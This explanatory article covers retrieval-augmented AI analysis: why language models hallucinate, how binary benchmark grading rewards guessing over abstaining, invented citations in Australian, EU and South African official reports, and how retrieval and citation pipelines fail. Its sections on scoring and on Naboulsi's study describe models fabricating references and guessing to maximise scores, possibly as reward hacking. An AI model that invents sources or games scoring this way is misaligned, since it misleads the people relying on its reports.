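# Retrieval-grounded AI analysis: how it differs from fluent guesswork, where it fails and how to audit it

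## Why fluent text is not evidence

Retrieval-grounded AI analysis uses language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write assessments based on documents. A model can answer a question from parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from training alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search first finds documents relevant to the question and passes stretches of them, called passages, to the model, which then writes its answer with these passages as input. In stricter forms of RAG, every claim in the answer points to a passage that the reader can open. A claim is the smallest statement that someone could check on its own.

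Retrieval-grounded analysis and guesswork produce the same kind of prose. A memo that a model writes from memory can have headings, measured conclusions and even footnotes. The lawyer, doctor, intelligence analyst or official who has to act on it cannot tell from the wording whether it is based on evidence.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the step again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

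p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until the model gives high probability to a vast body of text that people wrote. Whatever the model retains of that text, it retains in those numbers; hence "parametric" memory. It has no list of statements to consult. The training text also carries no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model meets only examples of fluent language.

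In ordinary text, a date nearly always follows the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", so the model puts nearly all its probability on dates. If the person is famous and their birthday appears often in the training text, one date gets most of the probability. If the person is obscure, the probability is spread over many dates, and the software still picks one. The reader sees a date in the same confident sentence either way. The spread of probability differs between the two cases, but the text doesn't reflect that difference unless later training has taught the model to express its doubt in words.

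*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests using facts about Kalai, a computer scientist. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, and asked it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and all were wrong. His birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university. ChatGPT named the right university and missed the year by one. All three titles were wrong, though each sounded like something a researcher in his field might have written. The usual word for a plausible falsehood of this kind is "hallucination".

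### Facts with no pattern behind them

Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors follow from pretraining itself, even on text free of mistakes. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the (true) training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. Now sort the pile with the model's own probabilities: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would sort well. So where the sorting has to go badly, the writing does too:

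rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and the term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect rivals. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that clears the 1/|E| threshold.

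Sorting works well where there is a rule to learn, which is why models seldom misspell words, but badly for facts that can't be derived from anything else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates this distinction, which goes back to earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, using the publication year of *The Shining* as an example. No rule makes it 1977, so a model can learn the year only by encountering it, preferably many times.

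For these arbitrary facts there is a sharper bound. Call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and let the singleton rate sr be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false output ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The authors' rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are worth a look, though. With 364 wrong dates per person and a million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 7.7%, before subtracting δ. With a billion examples the guarantee rises to about 19%.

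Singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, help estimate how much that text leaves out. Alan Turing observed that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. A model may well have memorised the one obituary that gives a particular man's birthday. But when a text contains many birthdays that appear only once, many others are missing from it, and for those the model has learned only the form of an answer.

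The theorem assumes that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that its questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. The authors expect real departures from most of these conditions to make hallucination worse, but the condition on δ can fail in a useful way. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that looked up a fixed list of questions and otherwise declined. Both have a large δ, so the bound does not constrain them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training need not. The result therefore concerns the pretrained model, and the 2025 paper states explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only there. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper on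 the same problem, derives a related limit. It shows that a model that puts probability on statements absent from its training text must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large that text grows.

Invented references, which have embarrassed governments and consultancies, do not fit the singleton explanation very well. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own theorem in the *Nature* version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They suggest, but do not test, that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a plain database does.

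### Grading that pays for guesses

After pretraining, developers train models to be helpful and to avoid falsehoods, and hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models. To explain why models still hallucinate, Kalai and his co-authors look at how the field scores models on benchmarks.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention (the model declines to answer for want of evidence) earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points for some threshold t between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect

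c − (1−c) × t/(1−t)

from answering. That exceeds zero exactly when c(1−t) > (1−c)t. Multiply out, and the two ct terms cancel to leave c > t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 points here, a slip that Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also notes; the *Nature* version has 3.) At t = 0 errors are free and any guess with some chance of success beats silence. A wild stab at a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and "I don't know" never scores at all.

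Most tests of language models set t at zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the 2025 paper reviews mark answers only as right or wrong. The table below applies the rule to results that OpenAI published for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

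| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for one answer at 60% confidence | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −212 | −651 |

The model that is wrong three times out of four scores higher on accuracy alone. If each wrong answer loses one point or more, that model scores lower than the other, and both score below the zero they would get by always abstaining.

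The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question so that a model can adjust. Kalai and colleagues tested this in the *Nature* paper with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. With a stated one-point penalty, the same safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, which supports the argument about incentives. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

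Moon tested twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected the models far more than the stakes did. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct and asked only whether to give it, the threshold made almost no difference. The study is a single-author preprint, and its models, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* test. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model that says "I don't know" has weighed its confidence against the consequences of a mistake.

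Access to documents does not remove the incentive to guess either. If a search finds no clear answer, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing, as the 2025 paper notes about RAG.

Asking a model for sources can lead it to fabricate more. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested fifteen versions of open models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, under several instructions. In the versions with training beyond the first stage, the estimated rate of fabrication rose from about 35% under a neutral prompt to about 75% under a prompt that called for citations. These percentages are not a reliable guide to everyday use, because a third of the questions had no correct citation by design, the language model that checked the citations tended to mark real ones as fake, and part of the rise came from the models citing more. Naboulsi also leaves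 open whether training rewards cause the behaviour, since obedience to the request could explain it. Still, an instruction to "include references" produces text that looks sourced, and only checking the references will show whether it is.

### Invented references in official reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The report, dated 4 July 2025, contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist, CFO Dive reported. A replacement that autumn made what DEWR (2025) called "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

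Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of its A$440,000 contract (roughly US$290,000). Press accounts don't make this clear, and a hurried reader of Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) could easily mistake the value of the whole contract for the refund. The Finance Department gave the refund figure to a Senate hearing in October 2025, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and a DEWR spokesperson separately told CFO Dive that it was over A$97,000.

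It is less clear how the errors got in. Deloitte disclosed in the revised report that it used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for parts of the technical work, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte to Repay Final Installment After Errors in A$440,000 Welfare Report*. It is unknown whether those tools could search for documents. According to an article reposted as RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a DEWR spokesman would not say whether the department blamed AI for the errors. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" and did not mention AI.

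DEWR says that the substance of the review stands and that no recommendation changed. A critic in the RealKM article replied that nobody can trust recommendations built on such a foundation. The department may be right, since a review of an IT system also relies on inspecting the system. But if an invented paper was the only support offered for a statement, that statement is unsupported. Finding a real paper later that agrees with it does not show that the original analysis had a basis.

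The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had similar trouble with two reports from October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, clicked on the footnote links and found that many did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, about 5%, according to figures from the magazine *Der Spiegel* cited in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. The researchers found strong signs that an AI system had made these sources up, though a dead link alone proves little because websites get reorganised. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page describes the purpose of footnotes in its flagship annual threat report as "to validate findings and statements". The agency had not disclosed any use of AI in the two reports, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, and it is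 not known which tool its staff used or whether the tool had search.

South Africa's case went furthest. The government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approval, and withdrew it on 26 April. The day before the withdrawal, the news site News24 revealed at least six made-up references, according to Ground News' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. Six is about 9% of the 67 sources listed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at "at least 10%" of the academic references, which need not conflict with News24's count because six is a minimum. The responsible department first maintained that the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance, African Insider reported. The minister, Solly Malatsi, later said that the failure had compromised the draft's integrity. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most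 plausible explanation", in a statement carried by Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). His explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one. Here too, it is not known which tool was used or whether it had access to search.

These percentages can't be taken as an error rate for AI-assisted reports in general, because these reports and the draft policy became news only because somebody checked them, and nobody knows how many similar documents went unchecked. The cases do show that invented sources can get past a large consultancy, a specialist EU agency and a national cabinet, even though they are among the easiest errors to check for.

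### Support, reliance, suitability and truth

A source that exists can still fail the reader in several ways. Four terms distinguish these failures, which the phrase "backed by a source" lumps together.

A passage gives *support* to a claim if, read in context, it establishes the claim. *Source reliance* means that the passage influenced what the model wrote. *Source suitability* means that the source deserves weight on the question because of the kind of source it is. *Truth* depends on how the world is, regardless of what anyone has written. Research papers use different terms for these properties. Many call support "citation correctness", some call it "faithfulness", and others reserve "faithful" for a citation that has both support and reliance.

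A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. For example, the claim "at a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 2 points" is supported by the 2025 preprint by Kalai and his co-authors, which prints exactly that. But the correct penalty is 3 points, because 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. A *grounded claim*, meaning one tied to an identified, retrievable passage that supports it, can always fail in this way because it inherits any errors in its source.

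The claim "Deloitte refunded A$97,587", cited to the Storyboard18 article, is true but not supported by its citation. The article was published before the amount was public and gives only the value of the contract, so a reader who follows the citation finds a different number. A careless checker might still accept the citation, since the article does discuss Deloitte, the refund and a sum of money.

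It is harder to see whether an answer relied on the source it cites. A model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday will almost certainly give the right date from parametric memory, because the date appears so often in training text. If the software then finds a web page with the same date and attaches it as a citation, the page supports the claim but had no influence on the answer. This hardly matters for Einstein's birthday, but it matters a great deal when the model's memory is outdated or wrong, because a process that writes first and then looks for agreement will miss the documents that disagree.

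Whether a source is suitable depends on what the reader wants to know. The Australian Greens' press release is a decent source for the size of the refund because it reports an official answer at a public hearing that anyone can look up. The release also asserts that Deloitte behaved unethically, but that is a statement by political opponents of the contract.

Five questions follow for anyone who has to rely on a document that an AI system helped to write:

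1. **Does the source exist?** The Australian, European and South African documents all failed here, on a question that a library catalogue or a working link can usually settle.
2. **Does it suit the question?** A real source may be too old or too partisan, or come from the wrong jurisdiction.
3. **Does it support the claim?** Somebody has to open the passage and read around it.
4. **Did it shape the answer?** The finished text cannot show this. It takes a record of what the model had in front of it, or an experiment that changes the source and watches whether the answer moves.
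5. **Do the facts support the conclusion?** Most assessments end in a judgement, a conclusion that no single source states and that the analyst or the model infers from several. Every footnote under it can be sound and the inference can still be bad.

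## How a retrieval system produces a cited answer

Suppose an official asks how much Deloitte refunded for its report on Australia's jobseeker penalties. The system can search a few thousand news articles, government web pages, hearing transcripts and press releases. A few contain the answer, A$97,587, but many more give A$440,000, the value of the whole contract. Before a model writes anything, software has to reduce these documents to a handful of passages, and every step loses some information.

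### Cutting documents into passages

The software first extracts plain text from each file. This step often damages tables and page layout, and it can lose whole documents. A scanned PDF with no text layer contains only images, and Claude can't cite such a file, according to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation.

A splitter then divides the text into passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping 100-word passages for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Splitting text this way can separate a sentence from the words that give it meaning. If a press release names Deloitte in one passage and says in the next that "the firm" repaid A$97,587, the second passage doesn't show who paid. Longer passages keep more context, but they surround the relevant fact with irrelevant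 text and take up more of the model's input. Some developers let neighbouring passages overlap or cut only at paragraph breaks. This helps keep a pronoun with the name it refers to, but it doesn't help with a term defined forty pages earlier.

### Searching by words and by meaning

Next, before anyone asks a question, the software builds an index. A keyword index lists, for every word, the passages that contain it. The usual scoring rule, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, with more for rare words ("Deloitte") than for common ones ("report"), and adjusts for the passage's length. BM25 ignores word order and synonyms, so a passage in which the firm "repaid" money gets no points for the word "refund".

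An embedding index stores a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each passage. A neural network called an encoder produces the vectors and is trained to place texts on the same subject close together. When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector. The search returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This allows a passage containing "repaid" to match a question about a "refund". But each passage's vector compresses a hundred words into one list before the question is known, so it can lose exact figures, names and the word "not". With millions of passages, the search is also usually approximate to save time, and may miss a good match.

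Lewis and colleagues compared the two kinds of search inside the same system. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system got 44.0% right with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. The encoder had trained on Natural Questions, which gave embeddings an advantage there, but they also led on another set, WebQuestions, by 44.9% to 36.6%. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, BM25 was slightly ahead, 75.1% to 74.5%. They suggest this is because FEVER claims center on names, which match word for word. Many questions about companies, statutes and drugs also center on names, which is a good reason to run both searches and merge the results, as many systems now do.

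A reranker then reorders the merged list by relevance. This model takes the question and one candidate passage together and outputs a relevance score, so it can pick up whether the passage deals with the refund or only mentions Deloitte. Running it on 21 million passages for every question would take far too much computation, so it processes only a shortlist. It can't recover a passage that the search missed, and any passage it ranks below the cut-off is dropped. A reranker isn't always worth adding. Lewis and colleagues used none and still beat a system that had one on Natural Questions, by 44.5% to 41.5%, though that system scored about a point higher on the standard test set of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

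The system passes several passages to the model in case the best one isn't ranked first. In the FEVER experiment, the top result came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases. At least one of the top ten results came from such an article in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the search had failed before the model began writing.

### A weighted sum over passages

Lewis and colleagues ran the language model on each passage separately. The question and one passage went in, a probability for any given answer came out, and the system added up the results:

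p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the passages that the search returned, five or ten of them in training. With x for the question, z for a passage and y₁ … y_N for the tokens of the answer, the full version is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The product is the ordinary token-by-token rule with a passage added to the model's input. The weights p(z | x) come from the search scores. The system raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of these exponentials over all the retrieved passages, as *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) describes.

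In an example with invented numbers, the search scores two passages. A press release that reports the refund gets 5.85, and a news article that gives only the contract value gets 5.00. These scores convert to weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Passage | Weight | Probability of "A$97,587" | Probability of "A$440,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| News article | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
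| Weighted sum | | 0.575 | 0.215 |

The right answer scores higher, at 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. Swapping the weights lowers the right answer's score to 0.275 and raises the wrong one's to 0.435, even though the language model is unchanged.

The weights always add up to one, even when every retrieved passage is useless, so they don't show whether the search found anything useful.

It does let us calculate each source's share of the answer, though. The press release contributed 0.56 of the 0.575, or about 97%. Few later designs make these shares so explicit.

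Lewis and colleagues also tried a variant, RAG-Token, that moves the sum inside the product:

p(y | x) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token mixes the passages afresh at every token, whereas the original version, RAG-Sequence, scores the whole answer against one passage at a time. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) draws the same contrast. Suppose two passages have equal weight, and an answer has two tokens. Passage A makes the first token likely (0.9) and the second unlikely (0.1), and passage B does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token averages the two passages' probabilities for each token, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mixing at every token suits an answer that has to combine two documents, but it also makes it easier to join an amount from one article to a date from another when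 the two don't belong together.

When a model would write the same words whichever passage it had, the shares fall back to the search weights and don't show how much it relied on any of the passages. In an example from the paper, RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that named two of his novels. The passage mentioning each novel had a high share as that title began, but the shares evened out after the title's first token. The model could finish the titles from parametric memory. Given only "The Sun", the same kind of model completed *The Sun Also Rises* without retrieval.

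### All the passages in one prompt

Most current systems have dropped the sum. The software writes a single prompt containing the instructions, the question and all the selected passages, and the model answers from that. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, describes this as the core of the RAG pattern. The probability of the answer becomes

p(y | x, z₁ … z_K) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z₁ … z_K, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

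with no p(z | x) anywhere. The model can now compare the press release with the news article and explain that one sum is the refund and the other the contract, which a system that takes passages one at a time can't do. In exchange, no explicit weight for each passage remains. The search scores usually stay out of the prompt, the influence of each passage is spread across the model's internal computation, and nobody can work out a figure like the 97% above from the formula.

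Space in the model's context is also limited. OpenAI caps the context for its web search tool at 128,000 tokens, even for models that accept more, so software has to shorten or leave out whatever doesn't fit. The reader doesn't see everything the model receives. In Anthropic's format, the model receives a document's title and "context" field but can't cite them. Anthropic's sample code fills the context field with "This is a trustworthy document." A publication date stored in that field could change the answer without appearing in a citation.

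The model then generates the answer, still drawing on its parametric memory. Willison warns that even with the right passages in the prompt, a model may answer from its training data or invent details. Lewis and colleagues measured a related case, using questions from Natural Questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Their system still got 11.8% of these right, where a program that copies answers out of passages would have scored zero. They count this as an advantage, which it is when only correctness is scored. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but a reader who wants to check one will find no retrieved passage that states it.

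### Agents that search more than once

So far the system has searched once, with the question as the user typed it. A search agent instead runs a language model in a loop. At each turn the model outputs either a command for the software or the final answer, and the software adds the result of each command to the model's input. OpenAI's web search tool has three commands for its reasoning models: run a search, open a page and find text within a page. The model can also answer without searching. An agent that starts with "Deloitte refund" might find only the contract value and a mention of a Senate hearing, then search for the hearing.

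OpenAI first sold this design as separate "deep research" models for long reports. In ChatGPT, a smaller model asked the user clarifying questions, another step rewrote the request as a detailed brief, and the research model then searched and wrote. Developers who called the research models directly got neither of the first two steps, according to OpenAI's guide, so a vague request went straight into the search. OpenAI shut down both research models on 23 July 2026 and names the more general GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, according to its *Deprecations*.

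Google still offers a dedicated agent, and *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes how it repeatedly plans, searches and reads before producing a report. The user can ask to see and change the plan first. A typical task takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens and costs $1 to $3. The larger version may take 160 searches and 900,000 tokens and cost $3 to $7. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

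Google also estimates that 50% to 70% of the input is cached, which normally means that the agent has already processed that text and is receiving it again. That leaves at most 125,000 new tokens for 80 searches, or around 1,600 per search. If the figures cover everything the agent takes in, it must often be working from extracts rather than whole documents.

With each turn, the report depends more on queries and pages the agent chose, but the finished text shows few of those choices. OpenAI's tool returns a log of the agent's actions, which usually includes the search queries. On request, it can also return every web address the model consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations. A reviewer should ask for that list, because a page the agent opened and then left out may contradict the report. For OpenAI's deep research models, its *Introduction to the Deep Research API* says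 developers could also inspect the reasoning steps and any code the agent ran.

### Three ways to attach a citation

The reader sees a small number or a link at the end of a sentence, which software can produce in three ways.

The simplest way to get citations is to ask the model for them. The prompt includes labeled passages and an instruction to put a label after each statement. The model generates these labels as tokens, like the rest of the sentence, so it can cite passage 7 when the prompt contained only five, or put quotation marks around words that no passage contains. A short program can catch both errors by looking up the label and searching the passage for the quotation, but a developer has to add it.

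Another way is to finish the text first and then find sources for it. The software searches with each sentence and attaches the best match. This works on any text, including one a person wrote, and it can flag sentences for which it finds no close match. The source certainly exists, but the search measures similarity, so it can attach an article that discusses the refund but gives only the value of the contract. The source also may not have influenced the answer, as with Einstein's birthday.

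Finally, the system can return exact quoted spans. According to Anthropic's announcement of its feature, the software splits each document into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The model includes citations in a fixed format in its answer, and the software converts these into locations and extracts the quoted text. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "the grass is green" comes back with the document's first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. For a PDF, the location is only a range of pages.

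Because the software copies the quotation, the model can't garble it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", and Anthropic says in a tutorial that the feature will not cite a document or location the developer did not supply. If the supplied documents are genuine, this rules out the invented papers and dead links found in the official reports described earlier.

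The mechanism can guarantee a valid pointer and an exact quotation, but not that the quoted passage supports the claim. The model still selects the span, so it could write "the grass is blue" and cite "The grass is green." The current documentation's promise of "the exact passages that support each claim" therefore goes further than the mechanism can guarantee. In its earlier text, Anthropic also reports that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotes in its own evaluations, but it gives no figures. Some claims may also have no citation. The software doesn't guarantee one for every value, so Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check for missing citations.

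| Method | Does the source exist? | Is the quotation exact? | Does the passage support the claim? | Did it influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the citation | Only if software checks | Only if software checks | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A second step finds a source | Yes | Yes, if software copies it | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The system returns an exact span | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

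Citations also vary in precision, whichever method produced them. OpenAI's web citations give a page's title and address, plus the start and end of the linked words in the answer, but not a position in the source. The reader knows which statement the link belongs to but still has to find the relevant passage on the page.

### What retrieval adds to an answer from memory

Retrieval improved accuracy in the 2020 experiments. Lewis and colleagues' system, which used a 400-million-parameter model to write its answers, searched Wikipedia and got 44.5% of Natural Questions right. A model with 11 billion parameters that worked from memory got 34.5%. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues. They judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue from the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. (The paper's text reports that both were factual in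 a further 17%, but its results table lists 11.7% for that and 17.7% for pairs in which both were poor.) All these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's systems.

Access to newer information is a more lasting advantage. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked a model who held them, first giving it a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search and then, without retraining it, a 2018 copy. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes that changing the index is enough to update what such a system can draw on. The index can also hold private information,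 such as a law firm's case files, which the model could not have learned from public text.

Retrieval also gives the reader source text to check. The index holds ordinary text, so someone who finds an error in a document can correct it or remove the document, whereas nobody can search a model's parameters for the sentence about Deloitte.

A retrieval system can also abstain because its search found nothing, and it can report what it searched for and where it looked, whereas a model working from memory has only its own probabilities to go on. Developers have to arrange for this, for example with a minimum search score or an explicit instruction. Google advises users to tell its research agent to mark missing figures as unavailable "rather than estimating", which suggests that the agent doesn't reliably do so unprompted.

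None of this makes a claim true, and the experiment with world leaders shows that even a source that was accurate when written can mislead. In 2018, the system with the 2016 index would often have named a president who had left office, and it could have cited a genuine passage as support.

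## When the search brings back the wrong evidence

An out-of-date index is one of five ways retrieval can leave a model with the wrong evidence. The table shows how each could affect an official who asks about Deloitte's refund and the report behind it.

| What went wrong | How it could happen to the official | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The document isn't in the collection | Someone assembled the collection before the Senate hearing that produced the refund figure | Adding documents |
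| The search doesn't find the document | The hearing transcript ranks 14th, and the model receives only ten passages | A better search, or more passages |
| The splitter cuts off a qualifier | One passage ends "no recommendation changed", and the next begins "according to the department" | Longer or overlapping passages |
| The copy is out of date | The collection holds the department's web page from autumn 2025, without the corrections of February 2026 | Fresh copies, with dates |
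| The source is the wrong kind | The top result is a blog post by a rival consultancy | Ranking or filtering by type of source |

The finished answer can look the same in all five cases. A reviewer needs the retrieved passages and the search log to find out what happened. A stronger language model may detect an old date or an author's conflict of interest, but it can't account for a document it never received.

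### Recall and precision

Developers usually score a search on test questions for which people have already marked the relevant documents. They calculate two figures over the top k results:

recall at k = (relevant documents in the top k) / (relevant documents in the whole collection)

precision at k = (relevant documents in the top k) / k

Recall drops when the search misses relevant material, and precision drops when it returns irrelevant material.

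Suppose a government lawyer asks whether a 2019 regulation still applies. The collection holds ten relevant documents: nine guidance notes on how to apply the regulation and a recent court ruling that struck it down. The search returns all nine notes and one irrelevant memo, so recall at 10 and precision are both 90%. Because the notes treat the regulation as valid, the model wrongly answers yes. Another search that returns the ruling, one note and eight irrelevant documents would score only 20% on both measures, yet it would give the model what it needs to answer correctly. Both measures count every relevant document equally, even though the ruling matters more here than all nine notes.

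*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports recall for a fairly typical system that combines keyword and embedding search. The researchers split the wiki of the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages and had a language model write each question from one of them. For 91.0% of the 700 questions that the collection could answer, the search returned the source passage in its top five. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already dropped questions for which a search with ten passages and a reranker failed to find the answer.

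Even 91% is low for a long report. If an assessment depends on ten facts, and the search has an independent 91% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

Passing more passages to the model cannot lower recall, but it adds irrelevant text. When Thakur and colleagues retrieved ten passages instead of five, models became less likely to indicate that the answer was missing.

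An organisation can check precision on its own documents by reading what the search returns. Recall is much harder to check because somebody has to know what the search missed, and nobody can list every relevant page on the open web.

### Sufficient context

A passage can be relevant and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in that text.

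In one of their examples, the question is where Bob was born. A passage stating that his mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer it. The context would be sufficient if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may combine facts from the context, but it mustn't add a missing one. In another example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about his train journey from Paris to Marseille makes it clear that he lives in France.

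The definition deliberately doesn't require A′ to be true, so that software can test for sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer. As a result, the nine guidance notes in the lawyer's case count as sufficient context for the wrong answer. A sufficiency test can catch a search that found too little to answer from, but not one that found a complete and outdated account.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then used Gemini to check standard test sets. In Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context.

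### When no passage contains the answer

If the retrieved text is insufficient, a model can abstain, answer from parametric memory or make something up. In the 2024 tests, models abstained less once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, because retrieval had made many questions answerable. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers where they should have abstained.

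Surprisingly, the models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to answers the models had learned in training, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and to passages that filled one gap in a chain of facts.

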